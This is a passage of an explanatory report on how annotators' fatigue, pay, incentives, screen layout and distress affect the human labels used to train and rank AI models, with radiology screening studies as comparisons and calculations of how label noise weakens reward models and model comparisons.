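The values 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The formula gives about 1,250 items per condition for detecting a rise in disagreement from 25% to 30%. The earlier design effect of 1.98 raises this to about 2,470. Two people must label each item, so comparing two conditions takes about 9,900 labels, which would cost just under $5,000 at 50 cents each.

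That design effect assumes 50 labels in a batch and a correlation of 0.02 between them. With the same correlation, batches of 25 would need about 1,850 items and batches of 100 about 3,720. Hidden repeats would be impractical as the main measure, since collecting 2,470 of them at a 5% repeat rate would take 49,400 labels per condition. A smaller number of repeats can still help explain a difference in the main comparison.

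Testing every combination of batch length and set size lets the project measure the effects of both with the same labels. But testing whether large sets do more damage in long batches than in short ones takes about four times as many items to detect a difference that is also five points. The project should also report how many annotators quit in each condition. If tired annotators abandon the long batches, the labels from those who remain could make long batches look harmless.

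## How do real annotation jobs differ from laboratory experiments?

In most annotation experiments, people work for less than an hour and lose little if they do badly. Paid annotators may do the work every day, under rules that determine how much they earn and whether they keep the job. These differences could change the labels, so even a sound experimental result may not hold in a paid job.

Public sources rarely report which tasks each annotator of AI outputs did or what material they had already seen, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Two other kinds of paid work are better documented. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes how people label search results for Microsoft's Bing. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024)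 analyses a year of X-ray readings from England's breast screening programme. The table compares both jobs with an online experiment from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports.

| | Online experiment | Search labelling | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | 2,784 people from a crowdworking site | Trained crowd workers | Radiologists and other qualified readers |
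| Training | Three tutorial screens and two examples | Tens of pages of guidelines, then a test | Professional qualification, and at least 5,000 cases a year |
| Amount of work | Ten tables, once | Sessions of any length, day or night | Sets of about 35 cases, often several in a row |
| Pay | £1.95, plus £0.75 for the most accurate tenth in half the groups | By the hour | Not reported |
| Checks | None, apart from the bonus | Audits against colleagues and specialists | A second reader, and follow-up for cancer |
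| What there is to find | Errors in 4 of the 7 scored tables | Pages of every quality | Cancer in about 1% of women |

### Search labelling at Microsoft

Bing's annotators score web pages for how well they answer a search. In the work that Thomas and colleagues examined most closely, annotators gave each page one of five grades, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (perfect).

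In April 2021, one of Bing's daily quality measures fell by almost 1.5 points, although it usually moves by about 0.1. The change came mainly from annotators in a few countries, and a major religious festival had just begun. When the team collected new labels, the measure returned to normal. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some annotators were tired or hungry, but couldn't interview them to check.

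They then looked for similar effects in Bing's ordinary labels.

| Condition | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Time of day | From 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
| Time since the session began | Scores rise by 1.1 points per hour |
| Seeing the same website again | Scores rise by 0.5 points each time |
| Position on the left of the screen | 2% more choices from experienced annotators, 51% more from novices |
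| Working on more kinds of task in a day | Accuracy on gold items falls by 0.3% per extra kind |

Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and highest in the morning and early afternoon. The highest and lowest differed by 6.5 points, while a new version of the search engine usually scores within a few points of the old one. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the annotation tasks for all systems at the same time, so that annotators don't score one version at night and another at lunchtime.

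The time-of-day effect remained after the researchers controlled for differences between annotators, so it doesn't arise only because stricter people work at night. But the hour itself may not be the cause, because annotators choose when to work, and someone labelling at 3 a.m. may be ill, worried or short of money. To isolate the effect of the hour, researchers would have to assign people to shifts at random.

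### Were the annotators getting tired?

Thomas and colleagues treated a break of more than an hour as the end of a session. Within a session, scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, or 0.013 points per label. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds. Annotators also sped up by 0.16 seconds with each label, and consecutive scores became more alike.

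The researchers attribute this to mental fatigue. A tired annotator may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check its expertise, date and relevance. This explanation is plausible, but the session analysis didn't compare the scores with correct answers, so it can't show that the later scores were worse. Annotators would also get faster as they learned what a typical page looks like, and they might stop marking pages down for trivial faults.

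Time of day may explain some of the rise in scores, because a session that starts at 8 a.m. runs into the hours when scores are highest anyway. When Thomas and colleagues analysed time of day and time in the session together, they found that scores rose during daytime sessions but fell during overnight ones. If fatigue simply pushed people towards "good", scores should rise at night too. They suggest that fatigue combines with other effects, such as mood.

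### First labels, left-hand pages and switching between tasks

Annotators' first label in a session predicted their later ones. Annotators who started with "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to label later items "bad" and 14% less likely to label them "perfect". Those who started with "perfect" were 47% more likely than usual to label later items "perfect". Thomas and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that an early judgement becomes the reference point for later ones.

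Those percentages could also come from lasting differences between annotators. A generous annotator will often rate the first page "perfect" and keep giving that rating, even if the first page has no influence on the later ones. These differences are large at Bing. After adjusting for time in the session, the typical scores of a fairly strict annotator and a fairly generous one (the 25th and 75th percentiles) differed by 13 points.

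Better evidence for anchoring is how quickly labels stopped resembling the first one. The second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and the effect disappeared soon after the tenth. A person who is generous in general would still be generous after ten pages. Anchoring, like inexperience, therefore matters most in short batches, where the first ten labels are a large share of the total.

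The left-side results are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which page appeared on which side. In one test, 1,000 novices compared two pages of search results that were identical except for one's glaring green background, which made it hard to read. They chose the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% of the time when it was on the right.

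Experienced annotators showed a much smaller position bias. They gave more than 50,000 judgements on about 5,000 pairs of result pages, with each pair shown five times in each arrangement. The reported 2% advantage for the left page and the test statistic are consistent with a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%. Experience may explain the smaller bias, but the pages also differed between the two tests. An experiment with novices could therefore overstate the position bias in a trained workforce.

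The result for task switching comes from more than 300 million small tasks done by over 100,000 people. Annotators worked on an average of 2.14 kinds of task a day, and those who worked on more kinds were slightly less accurate on gold items. But switching may not have caused the errors, and Thomas and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. Annotators who are doing badly may move to another task before the system blocks them, and people new to a task make mistakes while they learn.

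Annotators gave a website's pages higher scores the more often they had seen that site, by about two points between the first and fifth time. Some of this rise could reflect good judgement rather than familiarity, because the sites that appear most often in search results may also be the best, and the paper doesn't mention adjusting for each site's quality. With chatbots, an annotator who reads one model's answers every day may come to like its style. A developer could test this by randomly assigning annotators to see many or few of that model's answers, then comparing their ratings.

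### What do pay and penalties reward?

The annotators who scored Bing's pages had little financial reason to rush, because they earned an hourly wage. Annotators paid per item earn more by working faster. If a comparison of two chatbot answers pays 50 cents, an annotator who takes two and a half minutes earns $12 an hour, and one who takes a minute earns $30. Thomas and colleagues expect larger distortions among workers with less training, weaker checks and more reason to hurry, but they didn't test this.

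However, annotators who hurry can face consequences if they fail checks. On Microsoft's platform, the people who set a task can bar an annotator who disagrees too often with gold items or with other annotators. Thomas and colleagues note that most annotators have an incentive to finish as much work as possible without being flagged. They also warn that the limits on disagreement can be too strict, because the people who design a task know it so well that they may not see what confuses others.

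A penalty for disagreeing with colleagues may also lead annotators to choose the label they expect from others over the one they believe is right. An annotator who finds a joke hateful but expects others to call it harmless is safer choosing "harmless". Agreement would rise without anyone's judgement improving. In a short experiment with no risk of losing work, the same person would have less reason to guess what others will say. The experiment might therefore show more disagreement than the job but reflect annotators' opinions more accurately.

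### Accepting or correcting AI suggestions

Beck and colleagues studied pre-annotation, in which people check suggested labels. They gave each participant ten tables from company reports. A greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

The experiment randomly varied three things. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

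Participants who had to enter the right figure missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only clicked, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for other factors. The extra effort therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject a suggestion, without making them less accurate overall. That could still be a serious problem in safety work, where a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

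Accuracy was low for a task with correct answers. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. More careful reading alone would still have missed many of the rule errors. Average time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy, although the slowest participants did better in a model that controlled for other differences.

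Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. But the bonus was a weak incentive. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the fee. Losing access to future work is a much larger threat for someone who depends on the income, so this result is weak evidence about penalties in real jobs.

The study resembles paid annotation in that its participants were crowd workers and its tables were real. Participants who had also completed an earlier survey had typically done hundreds of tasks on the platform. However, the judging took only about nine minutes on average, with no long guidelines to learn and no audits. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good AI system, and people may miss more errors when errors are rare, as in the visual searches described earlier. Beck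 and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too short to show fatigue. They suggest that entering corrections could feel more burdensome as the work continues, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect in a long session.

There was also no group that worked without suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

### When annotators use AI tools of their own

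An annotator working from home can also paste two answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. The label would then record the chatbot's preference instead of the human preference the developer paid for. Annotators would be more tempted to do this if they were paid per item or had been reading all day.

The usual checks might not detect annotators who use a chatbot to label. A chatbot can answer many easy gold items correctly and doesn't get tired, so the labels could look unusually steady over a long session. If several annotators used the same chatbot, their agreement would also be misleadingly high. Beck and colleagues raise this problem for AI suggestions provided as part of the task. Annotators who have all seen the same suggestion may accept the same mistake, so their agreement can overstate the quality of their labels.

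None of these studies measured how often paid annotators secretly use AI tools, or how that affects preference and harm labels. A developer could give the same items, at the same pay, to people working under supervision and people working at home, then compare their labels. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove who had used a chatbot.

### Could distress change what annotators prefer?

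Safety labelling can expose people for hours to descriptions of violence, abuse and suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that the resulting strain could shift preference labels in a consistent direction. They predict that distressed annotators will favour answers that immediately acknowledge a user's feelings, offer unconditional reassurance and wait longer before suggesting practical help.

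Suppose a user writes that their father has died and they can't sleep. One answer expresses sympathy for several sentences, while another does so briefly and then suggests seeing a doctor. Under the hypothesis, an annotator who has spent the week reading about abuse would be more likely than usual to choose the first answer.

If this happened, collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the average preference as:

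observed preference = normal preference + (share of labels from distressed annotators × shift caused by distress)

If 20% of labels came from distressed annotators, and distress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer, the overall preference for that answer would rise by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Both the 20% and the 15 points are hypothetical, because nobody has measured either.

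The paper presents no data on annotators' preferences. It supports the hypothesis with psychological theory and reports about working conditions. The reports describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high workloads, insecure contracts and little mental health support, but they mostly concern content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about the people who rank chatbot answers. Distress could affect preference labels if the same workers moved between safety work and ranking, or if the prompts in ranking tasks were distressing.

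The direction of the shift is uncertain too. Annotators who read about suffering all day might become more responsive to sympathetic language, or they might grow numb to it or impatient with it. If they react in different ways, the average preference could stay the same while disagreement rises.

### Would the proposed audit find it?

The audit tests AI models, not annotators. Researchers would give a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. They would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure features such as the number of reassuring phrases and the ratio of reassuring sentences to practical suggestions. If the hypothesis is correct, affected models will be unusually reassuring on distressing topics but not on neutral ones.

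That pattern would be weak evidence that annotators were distressed. Deliberately training a chatbot to comfort grieving users would produce the same pattern, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list intentional design among the alternative explanations. They state that attributing the pattern to annotators would require data on individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

The planned pilot study would address the question even less directly. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model, to see whether the measurements are reliable. GPT-4o, another AI model, provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's training, so the pilot could show whether the tool detects changes in emotional style, but not whether human distress caused them.

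The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that annotators will favor reassuring answers more as they see more distressing content. AI companies may already have the records to check this. If they randomize the order of prompts separately for each annotator, some people will judge the same pair of answers soon after several distressing prompts and others after neutral ones. Comparing their choices would show the short-term effect of exposure. Detecting strain that builds up over months would require following the same people for longer, and a study that deliberately distressed annotators would raise ethical problems.

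### Radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists judged the same breast X-rays in the clinic and in a laboratory experiment. In the laboratory, they reread X-rays they had previously judged in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance there varied less from person to person (p < 0.01).

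This finding and the study described earlier, in which radiologists missed more cancers in their normal workload than in a test where half the cases had cancer, can both be true. The earlier study's result concerned missed cancers, while Gur and colleagues considered both missed cancers and false alarms. Radiologists who expect many cancers in a test may become quicker to call a woman back, which would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. A laboratory test can therefore make people look worse overall even though they find more cancers.

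Laboratory work on vigilance also led researchers to expect that X-ray readers would miss more cancers as they tired. In experiments from the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps performed worse after about half an hour. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a possible remedy in a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres. Two readers examine each woman's X-rays. In the trial, the second reader went through some batches in the same order as the first and others in reverse. Reversing the order meant that each reader saw first the cases the other saw last, so if fatigue caused misses, the pair should have found more cancers.

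Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection. HealthManagement (2016), a trade journal, reports that readers recalled 4.14% of women for further tests with the reversed order and 4.17% with the same order. The two readers disagreed on 3.43% of cases with the reversed order and 3.48% with the same order. The sets were short, with a median of 35 women, so the trial doesn't rule out fatigue in much longer sessions.

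### Two hundred cases without a break

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later used the trial's records to examine sessions of up to 200 cases. They counted a session as over when the reader made no decision for 20 minutes. As a session went on, readers became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests.

| Position in the session | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
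| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Most of the women who were no longer recalled did not have cancer, so overall accuracy improved. The researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection. The two readers saw some of the trial's sets in opposite orders, so the researchers could also check that the early cases weren't simply different from the later ones.

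Cancer detection did not fall significantly, but the data don't rule out a substantial fall. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that is a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%. The interval is wide even with a million women because cancer is so rare.

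*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings in Norway and found a small decline. According to the summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, cancer detections were 5% lower and false alarms 19% lower after 100 cases than in the first ten. The English estimate implies a fall of about 4% over 100 cases, so the two studies may agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Both fit a shift in the criterion, with readers needing more evidence before they recall a woman. In Norway, there were about 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed.

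Long shifts may harm accuracy more than long sessions do. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major errors appeared in 2% of their reports from the last two hours and 1% of their earlier ones. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found more major errors during longer shifts and towards the end of shifts. Both studies were observational, and cases that arrive late in a shift may be harder, but the findings are a reason not to treat the breast screening results as proof that long hours are safe.

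### What carries over from X-rays to text?

Reading X-rays resembles harm labelling in that the item stays on the screen until the person decides, unlike the brief signals in the clock experiments. The reader can also often choose when to take a break. In a study of airport baggage screening, people who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected as many simulated weapons as those who worked for 20 minutes. Annotators with similar freedom may also cope better than laboratory research on vigilance would predict.

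The change in readers' criterion probably carries over to annotation more readily than their accuracy does, because it doesn't depend on medical knowledge. Something similar may have happened at Bing, where scores rose during daytime sessions. Breaks also affected how often breast screening readers recalled women. They recalled about 5% at the start of the day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and the rate then fell in both cases. If harm annotators behave the same way, the share of answers they label harmful will depend partly on how a developer schedules their work and breaks.

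Going faster may do more damage with text than with X-rays, because a radiologist can take in much of an X-ray at a glance, while an annotator has to read an answer to know what it says. A radiologist who spends 19 fewer seconds on an X-ray may be searching more efficiently, but an annotator who spends 19 fewer seconds on a 300-word answer may have skipped about 80 words. The mammogram readers were also experts with a strong reason to care about each case, and follow-up tests would eventually show whether many of their decisions were right. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a British summary of the trial, limits its findings to programmes in which two people read every case, whereas many harm labels come from one person.

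Preference labelling is even less like the radiology tasks, because neither answer in a pair is a target to find. Growing reluctance to report a target has no obvious equivalent when the annotator must choose A or B. Fatigue might instead make people favour the shorter answer, the more familiar style or the answer on the left, but the radiology studies can't show which.

Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the trial's researchers suggested reading up to 60 cases in a batch is likely to help. Developers shouldn't adopt that number for text, because the trial's readers needed only about a minute per case, and a pair of long chatbot answers takes much longer.

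### Which way do short experiments probably err?

Short experiments with untrained volunteers probably exaggerate the random error and position bias in real annotation jobs. Bing's experienced annotators showed much less left-side bias than its novices, and radiologists varied less in the clinic than in the laboratory. Training and audits also remove some careless workers from paid jobs. Paid annotators' advantage over volunteers would be smaller, or might disappear, in jobs that offer little training and pay by the item.

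Annotators probably label a larger share of outputs as harmful in experiments that cover only the first few minutes than they would over a long session. Breast screening readers recalled fewer women as they went on, Bing's annotators gave higher scores during the day, and annotators in the 50-tweet experiment may have used fewer harm labels near the end. However, none of these studies used AI outputs, and Bing's overnight sessions showed the opposite pattern. The lower share from a long session could also be more accurate, as the lower recall rate was in breast screening.

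Experiments that last less than an hour probably underestimate the errors at the end of a very long day. They can't measure a decline that begins after eight or ten hours, and the trainee radiologists' errors suggest that such a decline can occur. It is unclear how much this would affect annotators, especially if they can stop when they are tired.

No study has compared labels of AI outputs with and without annotator distress, secret use of AI tools or strict penalties, so it is unknown whether these make labels more or less reliable. Each could make labels look more consistent while moving them away from what annotators would otherwise have chosen. The effect of showing more answers on a screen for months at a time is also unknown. Practice might make larger sets easier to judge, or annotators might learn to skim them.

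## What do these effects do to trained models and model rankings?

Labelling errors matter to a developer if they change what a model learns or which model ranks first. Random errors mostly make real differences look smaller, while systematic errors can make differences appear where none exist.

### Random errors shrink the gaps between scores

In log-odds, the Bradley-Terry formula from earlier is just the gap between the two answers' scores. If P is the chance of choosing A over B:

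ln(P / (1 − P)) = score of A − score of B

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on these gaps. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not affect training.

Suppose people would choose A over B 70% of the time, but lapses of attention reverse 10% of labels at random. The share choosing A becomes 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. The log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.66, so the reward model learns a gap between A and B that is 22% too small, and larger gaps shrink by more.

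| True chance of choosing A | Chance with 10% of labels flipped | True gap | Learned gap | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 31% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 54% |

A stays ahead in every row, and would at any flip rate below 50%. With more labels, the developer can be surer that A is ahead, but the estimate settles on 66%, not 70%. Someone who knew the flip rate could undo the shrinkage. Hidden repeats don't give that rate directly, because people also change their answers on close calls.

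Flipped labels shrink large gaps between reward scores by a greater proportion than small ones, so no single adjustment restores them all. An answer that is dangerously wrong may end up scored as only somewhat worse than a good one. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the harm would be easy to repair. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained InstructGPT to raise its reward score minus a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. Shrinking every gap by 22% has the same effect as making that penalty 28% heavier, which a developer can offset by lowering the penalty.

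Fatigue could also make answers harder to tell apart, which has a different effect from occasional slips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this difficulty by dividing the score gap between answers by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so annotators who would pick the better answer in a pair 90% of the time pick it only 75% of the time. In the paper's small simulated environment, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 did not harm the trained system, but raising it to 2.0 did.

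Random errors can also change a ranking if they affect some models more than others. Say people prefer model A to a common rival 70% of the time, and model B to the same rival 65% of the time. If tired annotators judge all of A's comparisons and flip 20% of them, A's win rate falls to 62%. B then ranks above A, and collecting more labels in the same way won't correct the order.

### What do reward models learn from flipped labels?

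*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested random flips directly by training reward models on Anthropic's public preference data with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in 0% to 50% of pairs. Swapping 10% of pairs lowered the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between the two answers fell much faster, halving when 16.3% of pairs were swapped for one model (DeBERTa) and 32.6% for another (Gemma-2-2B).

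A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of signal. The formula predicts that a flip rate of 32.6% would remove at least 65% of the gap, but the difference between the two models shows the formula's limits. A reward model's design and training evidently affect its score gaps too.

Even purely random label errors can also leave a reward model with a consistent bias toward superficial cues, such as longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, so that they contained no information about quality (the two figures use slightly different measures of correlation).

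Noisy labels affect some kinds of judgement more than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that 25% random noise reduced average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%. With that noise, accuracy was still 88.5% on the safety questions but only 67.8% on the difficult chat questions. The paper describes 100% noise as entirely random labels, so at 25% noise, probably a quarter of the labels were random, including some that were correct by chance. The safety result is reassuring for clear-cut harms, but it doesn't show that a reward model would learn about rare or well-hidden harms from noisy labels.

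The Bradley-Terry model allows for some labels that favour the lower-scoring answer, so these labels aren't all errors. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, 30% of careful labels will favour B. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated such labels, and 33.6% of its 300,000 labels differed from a noiseless annotator's choice. The paper's predicted trend still held, although the fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. The shrinkage in the table above comes from flips beyond this normal disagreement.

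Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had one right answer and all annotators erred independently at the same rate, each would have erred on about 16% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement must reflect differences in taste, so the share of careless errors was probably lower. When the team trained reward models on labels from four of five groups of annotators, the models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's 69.6% of the time. Part of what a reward model learns is therefore specific to the people who labelled its data.

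Errors in test labels can hide a model's progress. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), three annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. Reward models trained on single, sometimes conflicting judgements still did well on test pairs where the annotators agreed. But they scored almost the same as an untrained baseline when each test pair was labelled with one randomly chosen judgement. If 30% of test labels are wrong, for example, a model that improves from 70% to 80% accuracy appears to improve only from 58% to 62%. A developer with a limited budget might do better to collect extra judgements for the test set than for the training set.

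Statistical corrections recover some of the lost information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that gives less weight to comparisons whose labels look flipped. In its simulations, the method's estimates were off by about 38% when some labels were flipped and 18% when none were. An older method designed for uniformly random flips did almost as well. All the methods were tuned on a set of clean labels, which a real project may not have.

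### When one model always comes later in the batch

Systematic error is more dangerous when it coincides with the thing a developer wants to compare. Suppose annotators label batches of 50 outputs, with model A's outputs always in positions 1 to 25 and model B's in positions 26 to 50. The share of outputs they call offensive falls by 0.09 percentage points per position, roughly the slope in the 50-tweet experiment. B's outputs come 25 positions later on average, so B appears less offensive than an equally offensive A by:

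25 × 0.09 = 2.25 percentage points

The slope in that experiment was uncertain, and its plausible range of 0.5 to 8 points over the whole batch would produce a false gap of 0.3 to 4.1 points.

Collecting more batches makes a false gap more convincing. If about half the outputs are offensive and labels are independent, the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points with 100 batches, so a false gap of 2.25 points could be attributed to chance. With 1,000 batches, the standard error falls to 0.45 points, and the same gap, now five times the standard error, would be highly significant on any standard test.

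Shuffling the outputs separately for each annotator breaks the link between model and position. In a single shuffled batch, one model may still come slightly later by chance, typically creating a false gap of about 0.4 points in either direction. Averaged over 100 batches, the gap falls to about 0.04 points. Strictly alternating the models would also work fairly well, but if model A always went first, a false gap of 0.09 points would remain.

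Shuffling doesn't remove the drift itself. Both models would still look about 2.2 points less offensive than if annotators had judged every output by the standard they used for the first. This matters if a developer reports an absolute harm rate or compares it with an older rate from shorter batches. A reward model or classifier also learns the average standard in its training labels, as the classifiers trained on one-screen labels did in the layout experiment.

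For preference labels, the same confounding can involve the side of the screen. A developer can estimate the bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing the left answer = score of left answer − score of right answer + left-side advantage

This works only if each model appears on both sides. If model A is always on the left, there is no way to tell from the data whether raters prefer it for its quality or its position.

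Annotators can also confound comparisons between systems, because a lenient annotator who happens to rate most of one system's outputs will raise that system's average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in translation. Three professional translators rated every system's version of each of 181 documents, for English to German and English to Chinese. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They called a ranking stable if every significant difference between systems in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

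For English to German, giving the same annotator every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking, compared with assigning translations without restriction. Giving each annotator the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped, though generally less. The gain came from having people with the same scoring habits rate every system, not from comparing translations on screen, because annotators saw only one at a time. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, each annotator also scored every version of a document, whatever the set size, which may be one reason ranking stability hardly varied with set size.

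If a project has already handed out the work unevenly, it can adjust the scores afterwards. Riley and colleagues subtracted each annotator's average score and divided by the spread of that person's scores. This helped most when annotators had received different systems' outputs in uneven proportions. But an annotator who received worse outputs will look harsh, and the adjustment will remove part of a real difference. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because if every annotator drifts in the same way in every study, the same false gap will appear each time.

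### How much information does a ranking of nine hold?

A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. If the annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so the third comparison adds no information. There are 9! = 362,880 possible rankings, so one ranking can carry at most log2(9!), or about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices between two answers could carry 36 bits.

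The earlier example of an annotator with time to read 36 answers shows the difference this makes.

| Answers per screen | Screens | Pairwise comparisons | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 bits |
| 4 | 9 | 54 | 41 bits |
| 9 | 4 | 144 | 74 bits |

For the same amount of reading, ranking nine answers at a time instead of two yields eight times as many comparisons but at most about four times as much information. That is still a large gain if people rank nine answers as carefully as they compare two. The fourfold maximum assumes that every order is equally likely beforehand and that annotators make no errors.

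Errors in a ranking also come in clusters. An annotator who misreads the best of nine answers and puts it last reverses eight of the 36 pairwise comparisons in the ranking. Training a reward model on these as eight independent judgments would greatly overstate the evidence that the answer is bad.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem with InstructGPT. At first they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training answers too closely and predicted new choices worse. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight comparisons, so the model was adjusted eight times on the same text. They then kept all the comparisons from a prompt together in one training step and averaged them. The model no longer overfitted, and it was much more accurate on new comparisons. The change also saved computing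 time, because the model processed each answer only once.

Averaging also keeps prompts with more answers from getting more weight just because they produce more pairs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Without averaging, a ranking of nine answers would have six times the weight of a ranking of four. A developer can also model the whole ranking as one observation. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses both this approach and the pairwise one.

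Neither approach corrects errors in the ranking. If an annotator ranked all nine answers late in a long session and made a mistake, grouping the comparisons stops the reward model from counting that mistake 36 times, but the model still learns from it.

### How many judgements does it take to compare two models?

The number depends mainly on how close the models are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defines the preference margin, δ, as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of judgements is approximately:

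n = 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of judgements needed. If annotators randomly flip a share e of the labels, the margin δ also shrinks, to (1 − 2e)δ, which gives the figures in this table.

| True win rate | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 103 | 183 |
| 60% | 263 | 411 | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 1,644 | 2,922 |

With 10% of labels flipped, a comparison needs 56% more judgements, whatever the margin between the models. Showing three translations together saved 31% of the time per segment in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment. By the same reasoning, if a layout for preference labels saved as much time, it would give a clearer ranking for the same money as long as it flipped fewer than about 8.5% of otherwise accurate labels. This holds only if the extra errors are random and affect all models equally.

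Lee looked at real margins on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgements, six had a margin of ten points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points, which takes about 506 judgements to detect. Margins were also ten points or less in 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons between code generators.

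The paper's abstract says that most comparisons have small margins, but the median margin among its 34 Arena chatbot pairs was 32 points, which 26 judgements would be enough to detect. Lee attributes the large median to selection, because pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. The paper also claims larger margins for MT-Bench, a test with a fixed set of prompts, but the median it reports there is lower, at 28.5 points, and a slightly larger share of pairs are close. Neither difference is strong evidence, because there are only 15 MT-Bench pairs.

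These sample sizes are also minimums, because Lee leaves out ties and the formula assumes independent judgements. If a third of comparisons end in a tie, a developer needs 50% more comparisons. Lee found that similarity among judgements of the same prompt made no difference, but hardly any prompts on Arena appear more than once, so the check could not have found much. It also did not cover similarity among judgements from the same annotator or batch. With the earlier design effect of 1.98 (batches of 50 and a correlation of 0.02), a contest at 55% would need about 2,080 judgements.

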